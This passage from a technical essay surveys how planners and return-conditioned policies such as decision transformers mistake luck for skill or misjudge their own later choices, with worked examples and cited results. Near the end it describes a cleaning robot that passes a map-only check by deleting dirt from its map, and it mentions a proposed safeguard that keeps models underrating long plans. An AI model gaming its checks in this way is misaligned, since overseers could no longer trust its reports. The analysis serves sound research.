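The first row is plain conditioning, which Bhole and colleagues prove corresponds exactly to two equal, positive settings. The middle row is Levine's correction. The last row uses the same odds as the false model of Arriojas and colleagues, who then add a bonus to cancel the pessimism.

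Equal settings also make the problem much easier to compute. The exponentials of the values then follow a linear equation, and a programmer can estimate them by simulating the baseline policy and averaging, without working backward through every state. Solutions to simple tasks also combine into solutions to harder ones. Bhole and colleagues show that these advantages require equal settings, so a planner that corrects its optimism loses them.

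### Optimism as a taste for risk

One reason to leave the optimism alone is that exponential averages have long been used to represent attitudes to risk. An agent with a positive λ prefers more variable rewards, and one with a negative λ prefers less variable ones. Either agent can be right about every probability.

*Risk-sensitive control as inference with Rényi divergence* derives a family of risk-sensitive controllers by replacing the Kullback–Leibler divergence with the Rényi divergence, which has an adjustable order. Control is risk-averse when the order is above 1 and risk-seeking when it is below 1. Plain conditioning is the limiting case, with order 0. Kataoka, Teranishi and Fujisaki (2026), in *Equivalence Between Continuous-Time Risk-Sensitive Control and Rényi Divergence Minimization*, extend this connection between order and risk to systems that change continuously. Their proof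 requires noise and control to act on the system through the same channels, so that the controller could itself produce any steady push the noise might give. A motor working against gusts of wind might meet this condition, but a gambler who can only watch a roulette wheel does not.

Granados, Ebrahimi and Pacheco (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive Variational Actor-Critic*, built a learning program with adjustable sensitivity to risk. Their parameter β is the reciprocal of λ, so a small positive β makes the program strongly risk-seeking, a small negative β makes it strongly risk-averse, and a large β of either sign makes it nearly indifferent to risk. They illustrate this with a choice between a sure reward of 1, an even chance of 4 or nothing, and a one-in-ten chance of 10. The even chance has the highest average reward, 2, but with β = 1 the one-in-ten chance scores highest, at 7.7, compared with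 3.3 for the even chance and 1 for the sure reward. With β = −1, the sure reward scores highest, at 1, compared with 0.68 for the even chance and 0.11 for the one-in-ten chance.

The program learns one model of the world from experience and a second, tilted model that is either more or less favourable, depending on β. It practises in the tilted model but is penalised wherever the two models differ. On a grid with a cliff, where moves sometimes went in a random direction, the risk-seeking version took the shortest route and occasionally fell. The risk-averse version took a longer route away from the edge, and an ordinary learner took a route between the two.

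The same pattern appeared when an agent had to leave a square through its bottom edge. The reward grew toward the corners, but leaving through a side carried a penalty of 100. With β = 2 the agent headed for the corners despite the danger, and with β = −2 it stayed near the middle. In three simulated robot tasks, Granados and colleagues added random noise to the reward in one region. Their risk-averse version learned to avoid the region and earned more reward than three other risk-averse methods.

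These agents do what their designers asked. The optimism of plain conditioning is harder to defend as a preference, because a modeler can't adjust it separately. Scaling up the rewards to make the policy less random also makes it more risk-seeking, and no positive multiplier can make it risk-averse. The optimism looks more like a by-product of convenient mathematics than a deliberate choice.

Optimism can also help an agent learn. A well-known strategy for exploring an unfamiliar environment is to plan as if the most favourable model consistent with the data were true. The agent then either does well or discovers that the model is wrong. In *Tractable Optimism*, Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi and colleagues propose using the equal-penalty planner for this, since finding the most favourable model exactly is usually too hard. They leave open whether the strategy's guarantees still hold with this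 approximation, and how to keep the agent out of dangerous places it hasn't explored.

Optimism is justified when an agent gambles on a wheel whose odds it doesn't know, because each spin gives it information about those odds. If the agent already knows that it wins one time in ten, it learns nothing from another loss. The penalty on imagined dynamics doesn't distinguish these cases, since it lets the planner shift a well-measured probability in its favor as easily as a guessed one.

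### Telling a taste from a false belief

We cannot tell from an agent's choices alone whether it likes risk or imagines that it controls luck. The exponential average is the value of a gamble to an agent that uses the true odds and likes risk. It is also the value to an agent that imagines choosing the odds and incurring the divergence penalty for the change. Bhole and colleagues take this equality from the mathematics of finance. It holds for every gamble, so the two agents rank all their options identically.

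Even a bet on the outcome doesn't separate the two agents. Suppose both have taken the gamble with λ = 1, and someone offers a side bet that pays 1 if the wheel wins and costs 1 if it loses. The bet loses 0.8 on average, but it raises the gamble's value from −2.30 to −1.30 for both agents, so both accept. Swapping the prizes would expose an agent with the wrong odds, but it doesn't separate these two, because both gamble before and after the swap. Watching how they respond to losses doesn't help either, because the risk-lover expected to lose, and the other agent may have an accurate model that it distorts only when it plans.

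A forecast can still distinguish a risk-lover from an agent that imagines it has control, provided that no reward depends on the forecast. The risk-lover puts the chance of winning at the wheel at 10%, while the agent that imagines control puts it at 99.96%. The uncorrected planner in the windy maze failed this test.

An engineer can also look inside a program. The learner built by Granados and colleagues stores its true model and its tilted model separately, so it could use the tilted one to choose actions and the true one to make predictions. A planner that conditions on success also starts with the true odds, but it matters which odds the rest of the system receives. If a second program uses the planner's imagined trajectories, which all end in success, to decide whether a robot will need rescuing, it will send no one, even if the designers wanted a robot that takes risks.

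## Policies trained to reproduce high returns

The planners described so far have a model of the world and distort it when they condition on success. A program can make the same mistake without a model or explicit planning, just by learning which actions accompanied high rewards in past records and copying them.

A *return-conditioned policy* learns to predict each recorded action from the state and the *return*, which is the total reward of the trajectory containing that action. To use the policy, someone feeds in a high return as if it were already a fact, and the agent takes the action that the policy predicts. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, describe such an agent as assuming that the desired outcome will happen and then doing what it typically did when that outcome occurred.

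The method is popular because predicting recorded actions is ordinary supervised learning, which is usually stable and easy to debug. The main alternative estimates the value of each action from the estimated values of later ones, which often becomes unstable with large neural networks.

### The decision transformer

The best-known return-conditioned policy is the decision transformer, which Lili Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, predicts the next item in a sequence. In a decision transformer, the sequence cycles through the *return-to-go* (the sum of the rewards still to come), the state and the action. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) describes the ideal result as a family of policies, one for each target return.

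In training, the return-to-go is calculated from the known rewards of a finished trajectory, whereas in use it is a target that the user sets for the return they want. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how the agent uses this target. The network predicts an action from the target, the state and the recent history. The agent takes that action, observes the reward and the new state, subtracts the reward from the target, and repeats. An agent with a target of 10 that earns 3 will next aim for 7.

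By the same rule, an agent that loses 3 will next aim for 13. If the recorded agents only scored 13 from that position by taking wild risks, the policy will take them too, like a gambler chasing losses.

The target return is hard to choose. The agent may copy mediocre behaviour if the target is too low, and may behave unpredictably if the target is so high that the training data contains nothing like it.

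### Why a high return selects for luck

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, use Bayes' rule to work out what the policy learns from unlimited data:

$$\pi(a\mid s,g)=\beta(a\mid s)\,\frac{P_\beta(g\mid s,a)}{P_\beta(g\mid s)}$$

Here *g* is the target return and β is the *behaviour policy*, the one that produced the data. The new policy starts from the recorded frequency of each action and raises it if *g* was more common after that action. But *g* depends on everything that happened afterwards, including luck. (It also depends on the later choices of the behaviour policy, which the new policy may not repeat. That is a separate error.)

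Suppose the records cover 1,000 agents who tossed a coin to choose between the safe act and the gamble. About 500 played safe and got −3, 50 won the gamble and got 0, and 450 lost it and got −10. Only gamblers got 0, so a policy with a target of 0 gambles every time and gets −9 on average. The planner that conditions on success gambled only 67% of the time, because it gave the safe act some credit for a reward of −3. The return-conditioned policy gives the safe act no credit. It would still always gamble if only a few of the recorded agents had gambled and one of them had won.

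A target of −3 would make this policy choose the safe act every time. But the user would already have to know that −3 is the best achievable average, which is what they were trying to find out.

In other cases no target works. In an example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, with numbers filled in here, a good slot machine pays 1 with probability 0.9 and a bad one pays 1 with probability 0.1. The recorded players mostly used the bad one:

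| Machine | Players | Won 1 | Won 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Bad | 900 | 90 | 810 |

Half of the winners used the good machine, so a policy with a target of 1 chooses it half the time and wins 0.5 on average, when it could win 0.9 by always choosing it. With a target of 0, the policy chooses the good machine about 1% of the time.

The policy goes wrong because its choices reflect how often people tried each action, not only how well the action works. Risk-seeking can't explain this behaviour, because only two returns are possible and the good machine is more likely to give the higher one.

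### Gambling, Connect Four and 2048

Paster and colleagues tested the decision transformer on three tasks that involve chance. The simplest is a single choice among three actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 1. Half the time, the first gamble also gives 1, but its average is −2.5, so it must give −6 the other half. The second gamble averages about −5. The data came from an agent that chose at random.

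Of the recorded trajectories that earned a return of 1, two-thirds used the safe action and one-third used the first gamble. When asked for a return of 1, a policy that copies these proportions earns 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5), or about −0.17, on average. More data would only make the policy copy the proportions more exactly.

The second task is Connect Four, a board game in which players drop pieces into columns and try to get four in a row. The opponent plays perfectly, except that when it should play in the rightmost column, it fails to do so 20% of the time. The agent moves first, so it can force a win by playing perfectly. It can also stack four pieces in the rightmost column and hope the opponent doesn't block. Half of the data came from a nearly perfect player and half from an "exploiter" that played only in the rightmost column. Both kinds of win have a return of 1, so the return doesn't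 show whether a win came from skill or luck.

In the third task, a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, new tiles appear in random places and the agent earns 1 if it builds a tile worth 128. The researchers compared the decision transformer with their own method, ESPER, and with conservative Q-learning (CQL), which estimates the average value of each action and is deliberately pessimistic about actions that are rare in the data. These are the best scores, where 1 is the most that any policy can average:

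| Task | Decision transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.8 or 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Paster and colleagues give two scores for the decision transformer at Connect Four, 0.8 in their table and at most 0.2 in their text. A simpler network trained in the same way scored 0.24. Whether the decision transformer ranks above CQL depends on which figure is right, but even 0.8 is well short of the near-certain win that perfect play gives. In the game 2048, the decision transformer did no better when trained on all 5 million steps of data than when trained on 5% of them.

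### Labels that leave out luck

ESPER relabels the data before it trains a policy. First, one network sorts the trajectories into clusters, while a second network predicts each next state from the history and the cluster. The training rewards the first network when its clusters help to predict the agent's actions, and penalises it when they help to predict the next state. A cluster can therefore indicate that an agent gambled, but not whether it won. ESPER then replaces the return of each trajectory with the average return of its cluster, and trains an ordinary decision transformer on the new labels.

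With ideal clusters, every agent in the earlier example that took the gamble gets the label −9, including the winners. Every agent that chose the safe act gets −3. The highest label is now −3, and a policy with that target chooses the safe act.

A theorem explains why this works. A policy trained in this way can reliably reach a goal if and only if learning that a trajectory reached the goal would not change the probability of any next state, given the history so far. A return of 0 does not meet this condition, because learning that a trajectory reached it raises the probability of a winning spin from 10% to 100%.

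*Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) showed that the first version of the theorem was wrong, using a counterexample that involves no chance. An agent makes two yes-or-no choices in a row, and one cluster holds the trajectories in which the two choices match. A policy that is given only the current state has no record of the first choice, so its choices fail to match half of the time. Paster and colleagues corrected the theorem to require a policy with memory, though they found that policies without it worked well in practice. They also warn that ESPER needs a fairly good model of the dynamics, and that training its two networks against each other can be sensitive to settings such as the learning rate.

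Yang and colleagues had two further objections. ESPER doesn't deal with random rewards, and it may blend two very different behaviours that happen to have the same average return. Their own method, Dichotomy of Control, takes its name from the Stoic distinction between what we can control and what we can't. It replaces the return with a learned summary of the future, *z*, under two constraints:

$$I(r_t;\,z\mid h_t,a_t)=0,\qquad I(s_{t+1};\,z\mid h_t,a_t)=0$$

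Here $h_t$ is the history up to and including the current state, and *I* is *mutual information*, a measure of how much information one variable gives about another. The constraints require that *z* add no information about the next reward or the next state once the history and the action are known. The summary may still contain information about what the agent will do. In practice, the method penalises violations of the constraints, so it meets them only approximately.

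Limiting all information about the future, a common approach with such summaries, would not be enough. A strict limit also removes information about the agent's choices, while a loose one leaves in information about luck.

To choose an action, the program draws many values of *z*, estimates the average return for each, and gives the policy the value with the highest estimate. In an example from Yang and colleagues, one action yields a reward of 100 with probability 0.01 and nothing otherwise, while another always yields 10. The decision transformer, given a target return of 100, takes the first action, which returns 1 on average. Dichotomy of Control compares the average returns of 1 and 10 and takes the second action.

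Yang and colleagues prove that their method is *consistent*, meaning that the return it predicts for each *z* equals the average return the agent will get. The proof assumes that the networks learn perfectly and that the data reflect the true probabilities. Consistency doesn't guarantee an optimal policy. For example, a *z* that never varied would satisfy both constraints, but the policy would only imitate the recorded agents.

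On slot machines like those above, with 1,000 recorded plays, the return-conditioned policy chose between the machines about equally often, while Dichotomy of Control did almost as well as possible. On FrozenLake, a small grid where the agent often slips sideways, the two methods performed about equally when 30% of the recorded actions were random. When 70% were random, the decision transformer did little better than plain imitation, but Dichotomy of Control still learned a reasonable policy. Dichotomy of Control also generally did better on simulated robots with random noise added to their movements, especially harder ones such as a humanoid.

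### When asking for a high return works

Return conditioning can work well without any such repair. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a limit on how far a policy can fall short of its target. Let *f* be the target at the start, *J* the average return the policy actually earns, and *H* the number of steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1. Then

$$f-J\;\le\;\epsilon\Big(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\Big)H^2$$

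The number ε is the highest probability, at any step, that an action has something other than its usual result. Coverage, written α, is the fraction of recorded trajectories that achieved the target return. The proof also requires the target to fall by the amount of each reward received, as it does in the decision transformer.

With 10 steps, ε = 0.001 and α = 0.1, the shortfall is at most 1.2, out of a possible return of 10. If only one trajectory in 1,000 achieves the target return (α = 0.001), the limit rises to about 100, which is more than the possible return and so guarantees nothing. Flukes are then about as common as the target return, so they might account for every example of it.

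When the dynamics are fully deterministic, ε is 0. A policy with the right target is then optimal if the data contain that return, but the dataset may need to be very large. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a deterministic problem with $H$ steps in which the policy needs around $10^{H/2}$ trajectories to learn the better first move, or 10 billion for 20 steps. A method that learns the value of individual steps only needs data that include each step.

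Planners and return-conditioned policies differ in *stitching*, which means combining parts of different trajectories. Suppose one recorded traveller goes from A to B and then gets lost, while another starts at B and reaches C. A planner that combines steps can join the two trips to get from A to C. A return-conditioned policy has no example of the whole trip, and in general it can't learn to make it, even from unlimited data. It can therefore overestimate its influence by counting on luck it can't control, and underestimate it by missing results that its own actions could produce.

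Value-based methods beat return conditioning on most of the standard datasets the team tried. The decision transformer did best on manipulating a pen with a robot hand, where it had 25 good but imperfect human demonstrations to learn from. With 5,000 trajectories for the same task, the value-based methods caught up.

Collecting fresh data and retraining doesn't reliably fix the problem. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) studies policies that repeatedly learn from their own attempts. After each attempt, the learner treats the state it reached as if that had been its goal. These policies have a goal state instead of a target return, but *RvS* (2021) shows that the same training objective covers both.

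In the paper's example, the agent has two actions and two possible goals. Each action reaches its own goal 60% of the time and the other goal 40% of the time, so the best policy succeeds 60% of the time. The learner starts with that policy and is given each goal equally often. Of the attempts that end at a given goal, 60% used the right action for it and 40% used the wrong one and got there by chance. The retrained policy copies these proportions, so it succeeds only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time, and further rounds of retraining don't improve this. Choosing actions at random would succeed 50% of the time.

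*Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) points out that when an attempt misses its goal, the usual method ignores this evidence against the chosen action and only relabels the attempt as a success at reaching a different goal. The paper proposes a version that also learns from the failure.

Many practical tasks involve so little chance that these problems hardly matter. In *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues proved that such learners can come close to the best policy when the dynamics are close enough to deterministic. Their analysis covers goal-conditioned learning and decision transformers that keep training on new data, but it assumes a finite environment and a neural network that makes no errors. They also found environments with substantial chance where a tiny change in the odds shifted performance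 abruptly.

### Recent results in uncertain environments

Standard benchmarks often don't reveal the problem because they involve little or no chance. In *A Comparison Between Decision Transformers and Traditional Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025), the decision transformer matched two value-based methods on expert data from a simulated four-legged robot. But *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* lists confusing luck with skill as one of the method's fundamental limitations.

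*Selecting Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Stochastic Network Control* (Helson, Alizadeh and Giovanidis, 2026) measured the effect in a simulated mobile phone network. Five users move around among three base stations, and the agent adjusts how strong a signal must be before a station accepts a user. Half the data came from an expert policy and half from a mediocre one. When users moved more unpredictably, the mediocre policy sometimes beat the expert by luck.

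The researchers also tested a critic-guided decision transformer, which learns to favour actions with a high expected return. On a scale from 0 for a random policy to 100 for the expert, the scores were:

| Method | Limited movement | Unpredictable movement |
|---|---|---|
| Decision transformer | 95.1 | 81.5 |
| Critic-guided decision transformer | 95.6 | 83.0 |
| CQL | 94.6 | 84.8 |

Helson and colleagues recommend CQL as the more robust default. But in the unpredictable condition, scores varied by about 50 points between the 30 test runs, so each average is uncertain by about 9 points and the ranking could easily be due to chance. The decision transformer didn't collapse as it did in the gambling task. One likely reason is that users' movements can help or hurt any policy, so a high return is still some evidence of good choices, whereas in the gambling task, lucky high returns come from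 particular bad actions.

The problem takes another form in newer planners. *Scalable Decision-Making in Stochastic Environments through Learned Temporal Abstraction* (Luo, Pettet and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that compresses short sequences of actions into codes and then searches over the codes. If the codes also reflect returns, the same actions can get one code when they turn out well and another when they turn out badly. The planner then picks the code for the good outcome and overestimates the return. To avoid this, Luo and colleagues assign the codes without using the return and average over possible outcomes during the search. Their planner beat CQL and an earlier transformer-based planner on simulated robots with random dynamics.

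Diffusion planners repeat the original error almost exactly. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into realistic examples, which here are whole trajectories. *Fast Monte Carlo Tree Diffusion* (2025) describes the standard version, Diffuser, which generates states and actions together and weights each trajectory by the exponential of its estimated return. A review, *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making* (2025), formulates this as conditioning on the optimality variable, which is the method that overrates the gamble.

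Some recent diffusion planners avoid the issue by assuming that the next state is a fixed function of the current state and action, which leaves no luck for the planner to misjudge. *Tree-Guided Diffusion Planner* (2025) and *DDAT* (2025) both do this. *Diffusion-based Planning with Learned Viability Filters* (2025) instead generates several plans and executes the one that scores highest on a learned test of viability. *Diffusion Modulation via Environment Mechanism Modeling for Planning* (2026) uses a learned dynamics model to steer plans toward realistic transitions.

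Such a check can remove a plan in which a robot walks through a wall. It helps less with the gamble, because a winning spin is a realistic transition. To identify the plan as bad, the planner must also account for the nine in ten spins that lose.

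## Misjudging one's own later choices

A planner that conditions on success is too optimistic about luck, but it can also be too pessimistic about its own later choices. It scores a first step by averaging over later steps using the action prior, which usually means treating those choices as random. In fact, it will condition on success again at each later step and choose much better than chance. The agent at the door in the first section would make the same mistake if it left to avoid a gamble it would never have taken.

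### The mountain race

In *Incoherence in goal-conditioned autoregressive models*, Karwowski and Douglas (2025) illustrate the problem with a race. A runner chooses between a ridge trail and a forest trail, and each trail later forks. On the ridge, one branch leads quickly to the finish and the other ends in a chasm. In the forest, both branches lead slowly to the finish. A quick finish counts as a success with probability 1, a slow finish with probability 3/4, and the chasm with probability 0.

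If the action prior is a coin toss at every fork, the ridge leads to success with probability 1/2 and the forest with probability 3/4. A planner that conditions on success picks each trail in proportion to these probabilities, so it takes the ridge with probability 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.75) = 0.4. But the branch to the chasm never leads to success, so a planner that reaches the ridge will always take the other branch. The planner therefore prefers the forest, even though it would be certain to succeed on the ridge.

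The score of 1/2 would be right for a runner who was really going to toss a coin at the fork. The planner has found the trail that goes best if its later choices follow the prior, when it needed the trail that goes best if they follow its own policy. Karwowski and Douglas call this mismatch *incoherence*. (People who overrate their future resolve make the opposite mistake.)

Levine's correction for optimism about luck doesn't help here, because the runner's choices fully determine the route. The corrected planner also takes the ridge 40% of the time. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues' planning inference solves the problem, because it scores each trail by the best choice at the fork.

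The planner's objective includes entropy as well as reward, and the forest allows more entropy because a runner can finish by either branch. A modeler who wants varied behaviour may therefore accept the 40%, but a runner who only wants to succeed should take the ridge.

### Copying the winners

The idea comes from *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024), which studies what happens when someone turns a model that predicts agents into an agent. Like a return-conditioned policy, the resulting agent makes whatever move the model predicts for a player who won.

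In one example, a player lays down three cards, each a diamond or a heart. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and everything else loses. Among players who choose at random, those who open with a diamond win a quarter of the time, and those who open with a heart win half the time. A program that copies the winners therefore opens with a diamond only a third of the time. But when it does, it always plays two more diamonds and wins, because every winner who opened with a diamond did the same. The program wins two-thirds of its games overall, though it would win all of them if it always opened with a diamond.

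The shortfall grows with the number of good moves a plan needs. If the winning sequence were ten diamonds, only one in 512 random players who opened with a diamond would win, and the program would open with a diamond about 0.4% of the time.

Douglas and colleagues describe this as a kind of confounding. The recorded player's policy is a common cause of the first move and the later ones, so the first move is evidence about how the player will continue. Suppose a chess opening wins for the few experts who can follow it up and loses for the many novices who try it. A model trained on games from both groups will correctly treat the opening as a sign of a novice. A program that uses the model's predictions to choose its moves will tend to avoid the opening, even if it could play the follow-up. A larger model or more records of the same kind would not help, because the predictions about the recorded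 players are already correct.

### A measure of incoherence

To measure incoherence, Karwowski and Douglas score each action using the policy π that the agent will actually follow:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=r(s,a)+\log\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[e^{V^{\pi}(s')}\big],\qquad V^{\pi}(s)=\log\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[e^{Q^{\pi}(s,a)}\big]$$

These are the backward messages from control as inference, with π in place of the action prior. The exponential of $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the probability of success if the agent takes action *a* now and follows π afterwards. A second policy then favours the actions with higher scores:

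$$\pi^{\delta}(a\mid s)\propto e^{Q^{\pi}(s,a)/\delta}$$

A small δ makes this second policy pick the best action almost every time, and a large δ makes it nearly random. Incoherence is the divergence between the two policies, averaged over the states that the agent visits and added up over time:

$$\kappa_\delta(\pi)=\sum_t\mathbb{E}_{s_t\sim\pi}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi^{\delta}(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)$$

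A policy is *coherent* if this is zero. In the race, with δ = 1, the planner that takes the ridge 40% of the time has an incoherence of 0.059. A coherent runner would compare a ridge score of 1 with a forest score of 3/4 and take the ridge 4/7 (57%) of the time. A coherent policy need not be the best one, since this runner still often takes the lower-scoring forest. With δ = 0.1, a coherent runner would take the ridge 95% of the time.

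Douglas and colleagues had used a simpler definition of incoherence, which measures how much a policy changes when the planner conditions it on success once more. Under this definition, a policy that tries every action has zero incoherence only if all the actions in each state are equally good.

### Retraining on one's own behaviour

Both papers study the same cure. The program acts, and then conditions on success again, with its own latest policy in place of the old prior. Each round multiplies the probability of an action by its chance of success under the current policy:

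$$\pi_{k+1}(a\mid s)\propto\pi_k(a\mid s)\,e^{Q^{\pi_k}(s,a)}$$

In the race, the first round removes the chasm. From then on, the ridge succeeds with probability 1 and the forest with probability 3/4, so each further round multiplies the odds of taking the ridge by 4/3.

| Rounds | Chance of taking the ridge | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (coin tosses) | 50% | 62.5% |
| 1 | 40% | 85.0% |
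| 2 | 47% | 86.8% |
| 3 | 54% | 88.6% |
| 4 | 61% | 90.3% |
| 10 | 90% | 97.5% |

The chance of taking the ridge approaches 1 and passes 99% in the nineteenth round.

Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated rounds lead to an optimal policy, even if the dynamics involve chance. The proof requires a finite problem with a win-or-lose reward at the end. The starting policy must also give every action some probability in every state, because each round multiplies the existing probabilities and so cannot raise one that is zero. On the slot machines from the previous section, a second round would raise the use of the good machine from 50% to 90%, and a third would raise it to about 99%.

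The retraining that Štrupl and colleagues studied could make a good policy worse because it relabelled failures as successes at other goals. Here the goal stays the same and failures are not relabelled.

Karwowski and Douglas extend the result to rewards at every step. They state that the return never falls from one round to the next, but their proof shows only that the probability of success never falls. The expected reward also rises when the dynamics are deterministic, but it can fall when outcomes depend on chance. In the choice between the safe act and the gamble, the first three rounds raise the chance of gambling to 67%, 80% and 89%, and the average reward falls from −6 to −7.0, −7.8 and −8.3. Retraining makes the planner's view of its own later choices accurate, but the planner still exponentiates rewards before averaging over random outcomes.

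Incoherence disappears as the rounds continue, provided that δ also shrinks. If δ is 1/*k* after *k* rounds, the runner's incoherence falls from 0.059 after the first round to 0.018 after the tenth. If δ stayed at 1, incoherence would rise toward 0.56, because the retrained runner becomes more decisive than the policy used as the standard.

### Two equivalents of retraining

A modeler can get the same sequence of policies by keeping the old prior and changing the rewards. After each round, the modeler takes the original reward for each action and adds the logarithm of the probability that the latest policy gives it:

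$$r_{k}(s,a)=r(s,a)+\log\pi_{k}(a\mid s)$$

Karwowski and Douglas call this "folding the posterior into the reward", and prove that it matches retraining round by round under any dynamics. In the race, the imaginary coin toss at the fork still halves the ridge's score. But each forest branch now has a penalty of log ½, which halves the forest's score too, so the ridge is no longer at a disadvantage.

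A developer can also multiply all the rewards by *k* and condition once, which physicists would call lowering the temperature. With deterministic dynamics, this gives exactly the same policy as *k* rounds of retraining. For *k* = 3, the ridge still scores 1/2, but the forest's score drops to (3/4)³ = 0.42, so the planner takes the ridge 54% of the time, as in the table. Some retraining can therefore be replaced with extra computation at the time of use, for example by generating several candidates and keeping the best.

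This match no longer holds when actions have random outcomes. In a counterexample from Karwowski and Douglas, one state has a success probability of 1/3 and another 2/3. One action leads to the worse state three times in four, and the other leads to each state half the time. After two rounds of retraining, the agent takes the first action with probability 25/61, or 0.410. Doubling the rewards instead makes that probability 7/17, or 0.412. The results differ because retraining squares each action's average chance of success, while doubling the rewards averages the squares of those chances.

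The difference is small there but large for the gamble, which the planner takes 80% of the time after two rounds and 98% of the time with doubled rewards. The two procedures can also lead to opposite actions. If the wheel won only one time in 100, retraining would lead to the safe act, which succeeds with probability 0.05, compared with 0.01 for the gamble. Raising the multiplier would still lead to the gamble, because its best possible outcome is better.

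Karwowski and Douglas also describe a faster version of folding, which adds the logarithm to the previous round's reward instead of the original reward. Each round then doubles the effective multiplier. This shortcut matches retraining only under deterministic dynamics, and their formula for how quickly the return improves also holds only in that case.

### How much it matters in practice

Douglas and colleagues tested retraining in tic-tac-toe, using a small transformer trained on all 255,168 possible games. They conditioned it on winning and had it play against random moves, scoring 1 for a win and ½ for a draw. It averaged 0.71 when it moved first and 0.62 when it moved second. After two rounds of retraining on its own games, it averaged 0.83 and 0.68.

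But their measure of incoherence didn't fall steadily. In games where the model moved first, it fell from 4.5 to 4.0 and then rose to 4.6. This doesn't contradict the theory, which guarantees a fall only in the limit, but the experiment doesn't show that lower incoherence caused the better play.

In many tasks the error does no harm, because the action that is best when later play is random is also best when later play is good. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) found in *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* that reinforcement learning with large neural networks tends to succeed in such tasks and fail in others. One easy case is a task that rewards every correct action immediately. The mountain race is harder because a planner must settle the choice at the fork before it can score the trails. Karwowski and Douglas suspect that these learning programs behave roughly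 like planners that condition on success, but they leave the exact connection to future work.

Developers routinely retrain language models on the models' own outputs, and Douglas and colleagues suggest that this reduces incoherence as a side effect. They also suggest leaving some incoherence so that a powerful model underrates the long plans it could carry out. Any later training that rewarded success would tend to erode this safeguard.

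### The rent and the lottery

Even a planner that knows exactly how to succeed can badly misjudge its own later choices. Suppose an agent needs $200 for rent and has only $25. It can bet the money on a gamble that pays $200 one time in 16, or buy a lottery ticket, and it knows tomorrow's winning number.

Suppose the number has six digits. The action prior gives the gamble and the ticket probability one half each, and makes all ten digits equally likely at each place on the ticket. Under this prior, a ticket wins one time in a million. The gamble wins one time in 16, which is 62,500 times as often. A planner that conditions on success therefore gambles 99.998% of the time, and fails to make the rent about 15 times in 16.

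The agent's model correctly implies that the known number will win. But under the prior, this knowledge doesn't make the agent any more likely to enter that number. If the agent bought a ticket, it would condition on success at each digit and enter the right one.

The result depends on how the modeler divides up the actions. If "enter the winning number" were a single action with the same prior probability as the gamble, the planner would choose it 94% of the time, even though the lottery and the agent's knowledge would be unchanged.

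Retraining would fix this quickly if the agent could calculate the probabilities exactly. After the first round, each further round multiplies the odds of buying a ticket by 16, so the ticket becomes the more likely choice in the fifth round. But an agent that learned only from recorded attempts would need about two million random attempts to expect a single winning ticket, and without one it would never learn to buy any.

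One defence of the planner treats its bias as a model of limited thinking. This fits some algorithms, which search by trying random sequences of actions. They find common plans before rare ones, and giving them more time has much the same effect as multiplying the rewards. People generally don't plan this way, and neither do most AI systems. For example, someone who knew the winning number would enter it directly instead of typing random digits.

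### A planner that predicts itself

Another solution is to require the planner's prior over its own actions to be accurate. Garrabrant (2020), in the talk *What would I do*, does this with a *logical inductor*, an idealised algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them with more computation. *Logical Induction* contrasts such statements with coin tosses. More computation won't move the probability of heads from 50%, but enough of it can move the probability that a distant digit of π is 7 from 10% to nearly 0% or 100%. The output of a deterministic program is also a mathematical fact, so a program can use a logical inductor to predict its own choice.

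Garrabrant's agent can go left, which always wins, or right, which wins half the time. It predicts what it did, given that it won, and copies those probabilities. If it initially expects to go left with probability *p*, it will go left with probability

$$p'=\frac{p}{p+\tfrac12(1-p)}=\frac{2p}{1+p}$$

Starting from *p* = 1/2, this gives 2/3, and an ordinary planner that conditions on success would stop there. A logical inductor would detect that its prediction of 1/2 was wrong. In the long run its predictions must match what the agent does, so *p* and *p′* must be equal, which happens only at 0 and 1. Requiring them to be equal has the same effect as conditioning on success infinitely many times.

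An agent stuck at 0 would never go left, so it might never learn that left is better. Garrabrant therefore forces the agent to explore by making it take any action whose predicted probability falls below a small number ε. The agent then ends up going left with probability 1 − ε. Because only winning matters in this problem, the agent maximises expected utility apart from the exploration. In the rent problem, such an agent would predict that it was going to enter the right digits, so it would not score a ticket as if it were going to enter random ones.

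Garrabrant calls the exploration rule "pretty awful" because it makes the agent sometimes take the worse action, though more elaborate rules can make this increasingly rare. Logical inductors are also far too slow for practical use. Predicting its own choices accurately would not correct an agent's optimism about luck. If success were the artificial optimality variable instead of a real win, the agent choosing between the safe act and the gamble would learn to predict, correctly, that it would gamble.

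## Planning that changes beliefs instead of the world

A cleaning robot that stops when its map shows no dirt can finish by cleaning the floor or by deleting the dirt from the map. Deleting is quicker, and a test that checks only the map passes either way. This is wishful thinking in the ordinary sense, since the system reaches its goal by changing its belief about whether the goal is met. The robot does control its map, but it mistakenly treats this as control of the floor.

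The robot that edits its map has no accurate record to go back to, unlike a planner with optimistic dynamics, which can keep its accurate model.

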